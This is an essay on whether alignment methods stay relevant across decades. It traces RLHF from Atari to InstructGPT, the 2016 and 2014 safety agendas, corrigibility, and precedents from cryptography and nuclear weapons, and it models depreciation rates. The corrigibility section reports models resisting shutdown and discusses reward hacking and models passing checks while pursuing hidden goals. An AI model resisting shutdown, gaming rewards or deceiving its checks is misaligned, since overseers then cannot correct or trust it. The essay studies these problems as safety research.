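Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this approach to build a commercial product, InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and first trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty like the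 one from 2019. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the imitation and reinforcement learning runs together took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

The formula for predicting people's choices survived almost unchanged, as did the plan of learning a reward from comparisons and then training against it. Most of the rest changed, including the demonstrations, the penalty and the reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward also had a different role. In 2017 the agent learned its skills from the reward, whereas InstructGPT had already learned most of its skills from text, and the reward mainly directed them. The adaptation took five years from the Atari experiments, or six from the 2016 list, and very little effort compared with all AI research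 in those years. This was a success by the standard Christiano had set for scalable methods.

The training behind InstructGPT succeeded at making models helpful, but only partly at making them safe. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced output that was more toxic than GPT-3's.

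Training methods have kept changing since InstructGPT. According to the personal blog youngju.dev (2026), the standard way to train reasoning models is now a family of algorithms that reward each answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same question. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check instead of a human rater. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which dates from 2022, has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. Training against a reward is still common. A blog is weak evidence of what companies do in private, but if this one is right, human comparisons, which the 2017 method relied on, became less central within about four years of InstructGPT.

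### The other problems from 2016

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed. In 2016 the main difficulty was that people had limited time to evaluate a system's work. Amodei and colleagues imagined an ideal reward that measured how happy a user would be after studying the result for a few hours, and looked for approximations that took less of the user's time. This approach assumes that the user would eventually judge the result correctly. Burns, Engels and their colleagues experimented with weak overseers to prepare for systems whose work people can't judge however long they study it. Learning a reward model from a few comparisons saves time, but it doesn't solve this problem.

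Reward hacking has, if anything, become more relevant. A programming model that earns its reward by passing tests has the kind of formal objective that Amodei and colleagues warned about. They listed ten possible defences, some of which reappeared in later work. One was to combine several rewards, and Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models. Another was to train the reward model in advance and then fix it, though Amodei and colleagues cautioned that it could then no longer learn from new cases. Ziegler and colleagues compared fixed reward models with ones that kept learning. When the task was summarising online posts, raters preferred the model trained with the updated reward model 71% of the time, and the fixed version often led to inaccurate summaries. On simpler style tasks, the choice made no difference. The original ten defences did not include a penalty for drifting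 away from the original model, which became a standard defence.

In its section on safe exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested that a robot could first imitate human demonstrations and then limit how far it strayed from what it had learned. InstructGPT's training has the same structure, but its designers added the limit to keep the model from exploiting the reward model, not to prevent damage during training. The model only received prompts, wrote answers and got scores, so a bad answer couldn't damage anything while it learned. Safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the paper's five problems in 2016, yet it hardly arose for the first chatbots. It matters again when a model learns by operating real computers, where some mistakes are hard to undo.

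The 2016 list drew on statistics to address distributional shift. One technique gives extra weight to the training examples that resemble what the system will encounter in use. If pets are five times as common in offices as in the training data, each example with a pet counts five times. This breaks down when the two settings differ greatly, because a few unusual examples then largely determine what the system learns. Language models reduced the problem more crudely, by learning from such a broad range of text that fewer things are new to them. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages although more than 96% of its training prompts were in English. But broad training has not removed the problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report from 2024, still lists it with the cleaning robot as the example, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* counts robustness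 against deliberate attacks among the challenges that nobody had fully solved by March 2026.

### Penalties for side effects

Both lists include the idea of giving an AI system a reason to change the world as little as possible while it does its job. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking vases, but can't list everything else it might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a general measure of impact that designers could subtract from the reward for any task.

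The simplest way to penalize a robot for side effects is to measure how much the world has changed since it started, but a robot with this penalty would try to stop other people from changing anything. A better measure compares the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan is constantly changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

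Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent for having influence, using a mathematical measure of how precisely it can control what happens next. A button that cuts off power to a million homes gives an agent very little influence by this measure, because it offers only two options. Soares and Fallenstein had discussed a similar problem in 2014 under the name "domesticity". They asked how anyone could tell a system not to affect the physical world when its own memory is a physical object.

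By 2021, researchers had tested impact penalties in small simulated worlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a test in which an agent must cross a grid without changing it irreversibly, and a method that partly avoids side effects by treating the stated reward as incomplete. There is little sign that anyone went on to use impact penalties to train language models. InstructGPT's training method has none, and neither do the later methods that youngju.dev describes.

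Part of the reason is that a chatbot doesn't move around a room where it could break a vase. But language models also made the problem easier to state. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a designer really wants the system to do its task subject to common-sense constraints. They looked for a mathematical way to express those constraints because no system in 2016 had common sense. A language model has read a great deal about what people don't want broken, so its developers can put many of these constraints into words, although the model may not reliably obey them. If a future system learned only from reward, as Byrnes expects, the old work on impact penalties could become useful again.

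### The theory in the 2014 agenda

The first four topics of the MIRI agenda seem to have had the least effect on how companies build AI. The goal of each was a precise theory of something that language models now do, if imperfectly, without one.

The work on world models started from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which a learner sees a sequence one symbol at a time and guesses the next. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to go further and describe a learner that is itself part of the world it studies. Language models turned out to be more like Solomonoff's learner, since they also learn by predicting the next piece of a sequence. Nobody needed a theory of learners that are part of the world to build them, though such a theory may still be needed to explain what a model does once it acts in the world.

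Logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what follows from facts one already has, has a similar history. For example, someone might have the complete plans of a machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes, but no time to work out which one. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this doubt because it assumes that reasoners know everything that follows from what they know. A language model faces the same problem whenever it guesses whether a long program will run, and it relies on patterns it learned in training.

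The agenda's research on decision theory examined what an agent should do when it and an exact copy of itself can each cooperate or betray the other. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and favors betrayal, even though both copies will make the same choice and would do better by cooperating. This situation is no longer far-fetched, because companies run many copies of the same model at once. But developers don't install a decision theory in a language model, so even with a perfect answer, they would still need a way to get the model to follow it.

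Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the problem from earlier alignment research that has most clearly arisen in practice. An agent that designs a more intelligent successor can't check in advance everything the successor will do, since it would then have to be just as intelligent itself, so it has to trust the successor for more general reasons. Soares and Fallenstein studied this in formal logic. The agent can't rely on the obvious argument, that its own thinking is sound and its successor thinks the same way, because a theorem related to Gödel's shows that a system allowed to argue like this contradicts itself. The question had become urgent within twelve years. In 2026 AI was speeding up the development of new AI at Anthropic, but METR studied the process with benchmarks and internal company data instead of formal logic.

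Value learning did much better, at least as a choice of problem. Soares and Fallenstein argued that nobody could write out human intentions in full, so a system would have to learn them from examples, notice where the examples were ambiguous, and ask. Learning from human preferences does the first. Christiano and colleagues also tried a rough version of asking about ambiguities, by training several reward models and showing people the clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this made the results worse. Their method built on earlier reinforcement learning research, so its success is better evidence that the agenda chose a good problem than that MIRI's work on it was useful.

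MIRI was also adapting the agenda well before chatbots. Taylor (2016) reworked the agenda's ideas about learning values and tolerating errors into eight research areas for machine learning systems. Many of these areas already interested other researchers in the field.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, such as changing its preferences or switching it off. But an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off.

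The main formal proposal was older. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, pictured an AI with explosives attached and a person ready to set them off if it misbehaves. A clever AI would simply try to take control of the detonator, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it not care. Applied to an off switch, the idea is to pay the agent for what it loses by shutting down:

compensation = value the agent expects if nobody presses the button − value it expects if someone does

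Suppose the agent expects 10 units of value from finishing its work and 2 from shutting down. Adding 8 units to the value of shutting down makes the outcomes equal, so the agent has no reason to prevent or cause a press of its shutdown button. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues examined several such schemes, and none met all their requirements. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) described even this simple problem as "wide-open".

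The scheme is also hard to apply to a language model. Designers must add the payment to a utility function, a formula for how much the agent values each outcome, and developers of language models don't write one. They could add the payment to the reward during training, but the model might still learn a different goal from the one they rewarded.

The concept has lasted much better than the formula. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates it as four conditions: an agent should shut down when asked, have no incentive to prevent shutdown, have no incentive to cause it, and ensure that any agents it creates also respect shutdown commands. Nayebi wants to make this a testable principle for today's language-model assistants, partly because a small set of values should be easier to get right than all of human morality.

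*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down, and says that what an agent should do may depend on the circumstances. It also drops the rule that an agent must never cause its own shutdown, since people might want an agent to encourage its shutdown if carrying on would lead to catastrophe. In experimental work, *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any record of an AI agent at work into a test of how it responds to shutdown. It cites a 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, who found that unfinished tasks cause some leading language models to resist being shut down.

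Soares and Fallenstein asked readers to imagine the chagrin if, in a few decades, people urgently needed a mature theory of corrigibility and the field had not advanced. The need came after little more than one decade. Researchers have made progress, since they can now test for the failure that the 2015 paper described, but they still disagree about exactly what a corrigible system should do.

### How fair is the test?

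The test was easier in several ways than the one a 2030 solution would face. InstructGPT came out six years after the 2016 list, and even 2026 is only twelve years after the MIRI agenda, about half the gap in the running example. The paradigm also changed fairly little. The Atari agents of 2017 and the chatbots of 2022 were both neural networks that learned from reward. Adapting the method to a simulated brain would have required far more changes.

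The ideas also reached language models because some of the same people kept working on them. Christiano co-wrote the 2016 list and the 2017, 2019 and 2022 papers, and Amodei co-wrote all but the last. The 2019 and 2022 papers came from OpenAI, which was building the language models at the same time. These researchers knew which details of the method mattered and could try it on each new model, whereas engineers in 2055 might have only the papers.

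It is also unclear how much difference the early start made. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Böhm and colleagues had concurrently used human judgements to learn a reward for summaries. If nobody had done the Atari experiments, someone would probably have found a similar method for language models before long. It also helped that customers liked the results. Human feedback improved GPT-3 more than making it 100 times larger would have, so a company had good reason to adopt it for profit alone. Companies would have had less reason to adopt an alignment method that made systems safer but no more useful.

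In other ways the test was too hard. Amodei and colleagues called their suggestions preliminary, and Soares and Fallenstein mostly listed open questions, so it is not surprising that few of these became working methods. A finished solution would have worked on at least one kind of system, and more people would be available to adapt it. The field was tiny in 2014, whereas *AI in 2025* reports more than 300 people at a single alignment workshop.

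The poor result for theory is the hardest to interpret. When *MIRI's technical research agenda* appeared, a commenter doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capabilities existed, and expected the two to develop together. Ouyang and colleagues agreed, arguing that work on real systems shows researchers what fails. The history so far supports this view, since all three topics in use after adaptation are in use because of experiments on working systems. But the arrival of language models was a change from one kind of neural network to another, which suited people who had been experimenting on neural networks. Dewey thought the theory was most likely to matter if advanced AI looked quite unlike the systems of 2017, and that has not happened yet.

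## Have solutions in other fields stayed usable through decades of waiting?

Alignment research hasn't existed long enough to show how 25 years of waiting affects a method. But people in other fields have prepared for threats decades away, and in at least one case they had to revive a finished technique after years without practice.

### Few clear precedents

Solutions that stayed usable through decades of waiting are hard to find. Rick Korzekwa looked for some in *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), a report from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He wanted cases in which people had tackled a severe and complex problem decades in advance, without the backing of other scientists, experience of similar problems or much feedback on their progress. He gathered 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty, then spent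 about half an hour on each. He rated each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average.

| Criterion | Question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | How long before the threat did people act? | 20 |
| Feedback | Did they have to work without learning from mistakes? | 10 |
| Complex prediction | Did the solution depend on a complicated forecast? | 5 |
| Novelty | Was the threat too new for old solutions? | 3 |
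| Severity | Was the threat serious for the whole world? | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Did they act without wide scientific support? | 2 |
| Specificity | Was the solution of little use for anything else? | 2 |

Korzekwa found no clear example. His benchmark was physicist Leo Szilard's attempt in the 1930s to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret from Nazi Germany, which scored 7.24. The average was 5.6. The highest-scoring new case, at 7.11, was early action against antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming had warned about in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Korzekwa thought six cases were promising enough to investigate further, including work on encryption that quantum computers can't break.

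These scores are very rough. Korzekwa called his ratings highly subjective, and his high estimate for a case averaged 80% above his low one. For more than half the cases, the high estimate was above Szilard's score. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of weights. Under his scoring rule, acting 20 years ahead instead of 10 adds about 1.1 points to a case's total, which is most of the difference between Szilard's score and the average.

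He found that people nearly always had feedback. A high score on that criterion means little feedback, and the average was 3.8, with no case above 7. Even cases he had expected to lack feedback had some. The Swiss planned their National Redoubt, a system of defences against invasion, after watching which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars.

AI Impacts offered two interpretations of this. Feedback may be abundant, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too. Or AI risk may be a rare exception, because people must control the first dangerous system on the first attempt. Both could be partly right. Researchers who maintain a 2030 method could try it on every new model and learn a lot about whether it still makes models honest, but they couldn't safely test it on a system able to take control until such a system existed.

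The survey is weak evidence about how long solutions last, because Korzekwa rated how early people acted, not whether their work was still usable when the threat came. It does suggest that there are few good precedents for estimating how relevant a 25-year-old alignment method would be.

### What Sinick found

MIRI had commissioned a similar inquiry seven years earlier. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wanted someone to develop an objection to MIRI's own work, namely that nobody can know what to do about AI so far in advance. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Sinick, 2013) set out the worry that narrowly targeted efforts might have no lasting effect, miss their mark or backfire. If so, it might be better to improve the institutions that will handle future crises of all kinds.

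Sinick studied only a few cases, and MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions from them. The most instructive is that of Svante Arrhenius, who predicted in 1896 that carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. Scientists still use his equation relating temperature to carbon dioxide more than a century later. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to benefit humanity. If people had acted on his forecast and burned more, they would probably have done harm. His view of what to do about warming was wrong from the start, an example of what Ord calls nearsightedness, our poorer view of problems that are further off.

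The mathematician Norbert Wiener did worse, predicting that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far more severe than the Great Depression. Sinick thought Wiener had relied too heavily on one big idea and had hardly changed his mind as evidence came in. By contrast, Sinick came to admire *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book often mocked for failed prophecies of doom. Its main claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. Researchers could likewise state the conditions that an alignment method depends on.

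The closest case to a lasting "field" of trained people comes from India. The economist Lant Pritchett said that a think tank founded with Ford Foundation money seemed to achieve nothing for ten years. When India's economic crisis came in 1991, he said, most of the key officials who carried out the successful reforms had been influenced by the think tank. Sinick couldn't find a way to check the story.

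Sinick also judged Szilard's secret patent a poor example of foresight, because the destructive potential of a chain reaction seemed obvious and Szilard had fled the Nazis. Korzekwa's benchmark was therefore a case that Sinick had already dismissed. One reader of Sinick's plan objected more generally that many cases on his list were famous because they had been prescient or had a large impact, which made the ratio of successes to failures almost meaningless. Sinick replied that "meaningless" was too strong and that he was not simply counting successes.

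### Encryption that has to outlast quantum computers

Cryptography is a closer parallel, because cryptographers have had to build defences against a machine that does not yet exist. Public-key encryption allows two strangers to agree on a secret over an open network. It is secure because ordinary computers can't solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them quickly. Thirty years later, the US standards agency NIST (2024) published its first three finished standards for encryption designed to withstand such a computer, and urged administrators to start switching.

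One of the candidates, SIKE, failed during NIST's selection process. It was a version of a scheme from 2011, and it advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). In this scheme, two people each take a secret walk through a network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves and publish the curve where their walk ends. Each also publishes what the walk does to certain points on the starting curve, so that both can work out a shared secret.

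Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found in 2022 that these extra points revealed the secret. Their attack, which also exploits a special property of the starting curve, broke a version of SIKE in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC* quotes their explanation that the attack uses a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before the scheme.

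SIKE failed because of a flaw it had from the start, not because of any important change in computers or the threat. Cryptographers found the flaw after eleven years because they kept looking. An alignment method from 2030 might have a similar flaw, such as a way for a model to pass every check while pursuing another goal. A long gap would then help, provided that people spent it attacking the method. If they put the method away until 2055, it would still have the flaw, and they would have much less time to replace it.

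NIST also prepared for its chosen algorithms to fail. Schneier (2024), in *NIST Releases First Post-Quantum Encryption Algorithms*, noted that the agency was still evaluating possible backups, including three for general encryption that depend on a different kind of mathematical problem from the new standard. These backups protect users only if the two problems don't share a weakness. The same is true of backup alignment methods. Suppose that two methods each have a 20% chance of working in 2055. If their chances are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one works. But if both depend on the model having learned from human text, and the 2055 system hasn't, both will fail.

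### Mosca's rule

A working replacement for vulnerable encryption is useless until people install it. According to Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing*, a company can remove malware or patch a bug once it finds them, but replacing the cryptography underneath a whole system takes many years. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) argued that organisations must therefore switch before large quantum computers exist, and even earlier if their data has to stay secret for a long time.

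Michele Mosca's rule for deciding when to start, which the security company Utimaco explains in Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, is that an organisation is in trouble if

X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years its data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and Z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old kind.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years and needs 8 years to switch to new encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is 15 years away. Records the hospital sends with the old encryption in year 8 must stay secret until year 18, but a thief who copied them could read them in year 15. To prevent this, the hospital should have started switching three years ago.

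Z is uncertain. In April 2015 Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key encryption by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. On those odds, an organisation that needed 16 years for X and Y together would have had an even chance of being too late even if it had started that month.

### Where the parallel fails

Cryptographers have known since 1994 that they must defend against Shor's algorithm. It is a mathematical procedure, so it works the same way however the quantum computer is built, and a researcher can check on paper whether it breaks a proposed encryption scheme. In 2030, alignment researchers will have no comparable description of the AI system that arrives in 2055. They may not know whether it learns from text, whether anyone can read its reasoning or what people will use it for. They also lack an agreed definition of success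 as clear as "nobody can recover the key".

Alignment could be easier than encryption in one respect, because developers choose how to train an AI system and may be able to prevent it from becoming an adversary at all, whereas encryption must withstand every attacker who will ever try to break it. But if the training fails, developers face an adversary whose abilities nobody could specify in advance.

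The new standards also have not been tested against a quantum computer powerful enough to threaten the old encryption, because NIST finished them before anyone had one. They show that people can prepare for a well-defined threat decades ahead, but not that the result will hold. Alignment researchers have a much vaguer target, so they should expect more of their candidate solutions to fail, as SIKE did.

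### How finished know-how disappears

A solution can also be lost when the problem hasn't changed. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons designers depend on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully write down. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it. If weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors, anyone who wanted to resume it would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

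Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is what happened when other countries tried to copy the first atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, though several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb.

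Tacit knowledge can't explain the whole delay, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude weapon reasonably quickly. But detailed plans clearly saved the copiers less time than one might expect.

The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that American weapons scientists were building an archive of their know-how because they feared that without it the country might be unable to maintain its stockpile in 10 or 20 years. Part of that fear soon came true with Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, decided in 2000 to make Fogbank again after a break of roughly a decade. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, NNSA had kept few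 records of the process, almost all the experts had retired or left, and contractors had dismantled the main production plant.

Staff used historical records to rebuild the process for making Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons, in a new plant. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports, based on a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that the new Fogbank lacked an impurity the warhead needed. Staff had to change the process to put it back. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, and the problems cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute.

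In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said that it had never lost the recipe, but that retirements had made it harder to rebuild production. GAO put much of the blame on management, because the agency had foreseen the risk in 2000 and then failed to carry out its own plan to address it. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns for disarmament, drew the more hopeful lesson that the agency recovered the knowledge once it made this a priority. Whichever account is right, the agency took about eight years to resume production of the finished product.

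If AI development were deliberately halted, the 2030 recipe should still fit the shelved systems, as the Fogbank recipe still fitted the W76, but the engineers who resume the work might no longer know why it worked. For example, the original training data might have included messy, repetitive conversations that happened to teach the model to admit mistakes, and a later team might remove them to make the data cleaner. AI developers have an advantage over weapons makers because they can store exact copies of code, data and trained models. A later team could compare its new model with the old one and notice that something was missing, though it might take a long time to find out what.

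### Upkeep

The people who finish a solution in 2030 could make this less likely by writing down what each step assumes and how to check it. For the rating step, they might record that raters must catch at least 90% of deliberately planted errors. Their successors would then know when to stop relying on raters, and when a precaution had become unnecessary. While refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, the NNSA tried to develop a new material because the original one failed under certain conditions. GAO found that the NNSA was testing the bomb against a 1960s military requirement that nobody needed any more. The work added $11 million to the programme's cost before the military changed its requirements and the agency went back to the original material.

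Written assumptions won't cover anything their writers failed to notice, so someone also has to keep using the method. The NNSA planned to practise making Fogbank in a small pilot plant while the new plant was under construction. It used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, moved the money elsewhere, and resumed in 2004, when staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the material's quality. An alignment team could similarly apply the whole 2030 method to a small model of each new generation and pay outsiders to try to break it. New staff would learn by working alongside people who already knew the method.

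Upkeep would take far less work than developing the method. A team of 20 working from 2030 to 2055 would put in 500 working years. If the method originally saved researchers 10,000 working years, upkeep would save more work than it took if it raised the method's relevance in 2055 by more than 0.05, for example from 0.2 to 0.26. That seems achievable if the main danger is forgetting. If the paradigm changes completely, the team might preserve a method that nobody can use, and it would do better to work on the new systems.

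Commercial use can keep a method maintained without dedicated funding, as it has for human feedback. A safety method that brings in no revenue needs a funder willing to pay for decades of practice with few visible results. The NNSA's experience with the pilot plant suggests that such work is easy to cut when something more urgent comes up.

Adoption takes time as well. Mosca's X has no close equivalent in alignment, but Y would be the time developers need to adapt the old method, test it and build it into their systems. Z would be the time between learning the new system's design and deploying the system, because developers can't finish adapting the method to a design they don't know. Suppose the system is due in 2055, its design becomes clear in 2053 and the adaptation takes three years. The method will be ready in 2056, a year late, even though it was found 25 years before the deployment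 date. The developers could delay the system by a year, if competition allows. A team that had practised on every earlier generation might need only one year and finish in 2054.

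## How can the loss of relevance over time be calculated?

The simplest way to calculate how much relevance survives a gap is to assume that alignment work loses the same share of what is left every year:

relevance after t years = e^(−depreciation rate × t)

If a method loses relevance at 3% a year, it keeps about 97% after one year, 94% after two and half after about 23. The half-life is 0.69 divided by the rate, so doubling the rate halves the half-life. The formula needs only the rate, but the rate is hard to choose, and there are reasons to doubt that relevance falls this smoothly.

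### A model in which research fades

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, needed such a number to work out how fast a philanthropic funder should spend money meant to make AGI go well. Their funder can save the money, spend it on research, or spend it on influence over the people who develop AI. "Research" here includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. With their best guesses for research filled in, the stock changes each year as follows:

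yearly change in research = spending^0.3 × research^α − 0.03 × research

The exponent 0.3 represents diminishing returns, so doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. The exponent α is positive if existing research makes new research cheaper and negative if it makes new research more expensive. Cook and Corlouer couldn't tell which effect was larger, so they set α to zero. The last term is depreciation, which happens when old work becomes less relevant or when people forget it or lose access to it. Cook and Corlouer expect influence to fade much faster than research, at 25% a year, partly because the companies that a funder can influence may stop being the ones that matter.

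Research and influence together make up preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well, if it arrives in a given year, is an S-shaped function of preparedness in that year:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (preparedness − midpoint)))

The midpoint is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success. Because of the S-shape, losing half the research can reduce that chance by more or less than half. Suppose that only research matters, the midpoint is 30 units and the steepness is 0.15, the value Cook and Corlouer chose. A field with 40 units then has an 82% chance of success, which falls to 18% if half its research becomes irrelevant. A field with 80 units could lose half and still have an 82% chance.

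Finally, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, and adds up the results. It also discounts later years by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might come first, so a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the paper thought 2% was much too high to account for other catastrophes.

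Cook and Corlouer's best guesses implied that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and as much as 35% if AGI was likely to come soon and safety was hard. Funders were then spending at most 3%. In a later simulation that drew most of the parameters at random from plausible ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. These results are now hard to apply, because more than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as available to the effective altruism movement was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed a month later, in November 2022.

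A second version of the model deals more directly with work that soon goes out of date. In it, the funder builds up things that grow, such as skills and trust, and later uses them for direct work, such as adding safety features to current systems. With a median arrival date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan at first put no more than about 3% a year into direct work. The heaviest spending began only after the most likely arrival date. The forum commenter found this so counterintuitive that they asked whether it refuted the model.

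Cook estimated the model's roughly 40 parameters and said he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". His 90% confidence interval for the depreciation of research was 1% to 20% a year. At 1%, research would lose half its value in 69 years, and at 20%, in three and a half.

Cook and Corlouer expect the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for, especially if AGI is far off. This omission hardly matters if outsiders do little research, but if they do a lot, the funder's own schedule makes little difference. One remedy they suggest is to treat the funder as only speeding up progress that would happen anyway. For the 2030 method, this bears more on whether it was worth producing than on whether it still works.

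### The guess about language models

To get a feel for the rate, Cook and Corlouer ask what fraction of research on the language models of 2022 would be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. They guess 1% to 30%. To turn such a guess into a yearly rate, one takes the natural logarithm of the fraction and divides by the number of years. They divide by 38, but 2050 was only 28 years away. (They also print 12% as the answer at both ends of the range, although a fraction of 30% over 38 years works out at 3%.) The corrected rates are

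−ln(0.01) / 28 ≈ 16% a year, and −ln(0.30) / 28 ≈ 4% a year

The 3% they use in the model is therefore slower than even the optimistic end of their own guess, and would leave 43% of the research useful in 2050. The guessed range of 4% to 16% fits the 2030 solution in the running example better, because the guess covers only research on language models and the solution is a method for them. They could still defend 3% for the field's whole stock in 2022, which also included theory and skilled people, because those may last longer.

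The choice of rate matters a lot over a long gap. The table shows the simple formula applied at several rates to a solution finished in 2030. The figures are illustrative and do not come from Cook and Corlouer.

| Depreciation rate | Half-life | Left in 2035 | Left in 2045 | Left in 2055 | Left in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 95% | 86% | 78% | 74% |
| 3% | 23 years | 86% | 64% | 47% | 41% |
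| 4% | 17 years | 82% | 55% | 37% | 30% |
| 16% | 4.3 years | 45% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 37% | 5% | 1% | under 1% |

After five years, the solution has about twice as much relevance left if it depreciates at 3% a year as it does at 16%. After 30 years, it has about 50 times as much. A field whose results are worth 10,000 working years must add about 300 working years of results each year to offset depreciation at 3%, or 1,600 at 16%. Either would take far more people than the team of 20 that might keep a method from being forgotten, because most of the loss comes from changes in AI.

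Since the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain, the expected relevance is an average over possible dates, weighted by their probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it arrives five years after the solution, a 30% chance of 15 years and a 20% chance of 30. If relevance decays at 3% a year, the expected relevance is 70%, and at 16% it is 25%. At the higher rate, almost nine-tenths of the expected relevance comes from the five-year scenario.

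Someone unsure of the annual rate of loss should average the outcomes rather than the rates. If 3% and 16% are equally likely, a solution keeps either 41% or 1% of its relevance after 30 years, which averages to 21%. Using the average rate, 9.5%, would give only 6%. Nearly all of the 21% comes from the possibility that the rate is low, and expected relevance depends more on that possibility as the gap grows longer.

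### How fast other research loses value

Economists have tried to measure how fast research depreciates, partly because statistical offices need a rate to count research as an investment. Their estimates differ as much as the guesses for alignment. *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017) lists earlier results ranging from almost zero to almost 50% a year. In *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, Hall (2005) applied two methods to the same data on American manufacturing firms. The rate was near zero when she estimated how much past research contributed to production, and 20–40% when she used the firms' market value.

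Most of these studies measure how fast research stops earning money for whoever paid for it. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, used the annual renewal fees on European patents in the 1930s. An owner should let a patent lapse once it earns less than the fee, so the share of patents renewed at each age indicates how quickly the income falls. They estimated that it falls by 25% a year, with a 95% interval from 18% to 36%. Li and Hall (2020), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, found rates generally above 15% in American high-tech industries.

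Such rates are probably too high for alignment. Pakes and Schankerman stress that a patent's owner loses income because rivals copy the invention or replace it with something better, not because the knowledge behind it becomes less productive. An alignment method that every AI developer has copied is a success, though the same copying would hurt a patent owner. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe make the same point about inventions in general and conclude that an invention's value to society should fall more slowly than its value to its owner. Their *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations* (2018), which used survey data on the income from Australian patents, estimates that even the value to the owner falls by only 2–7% a year.

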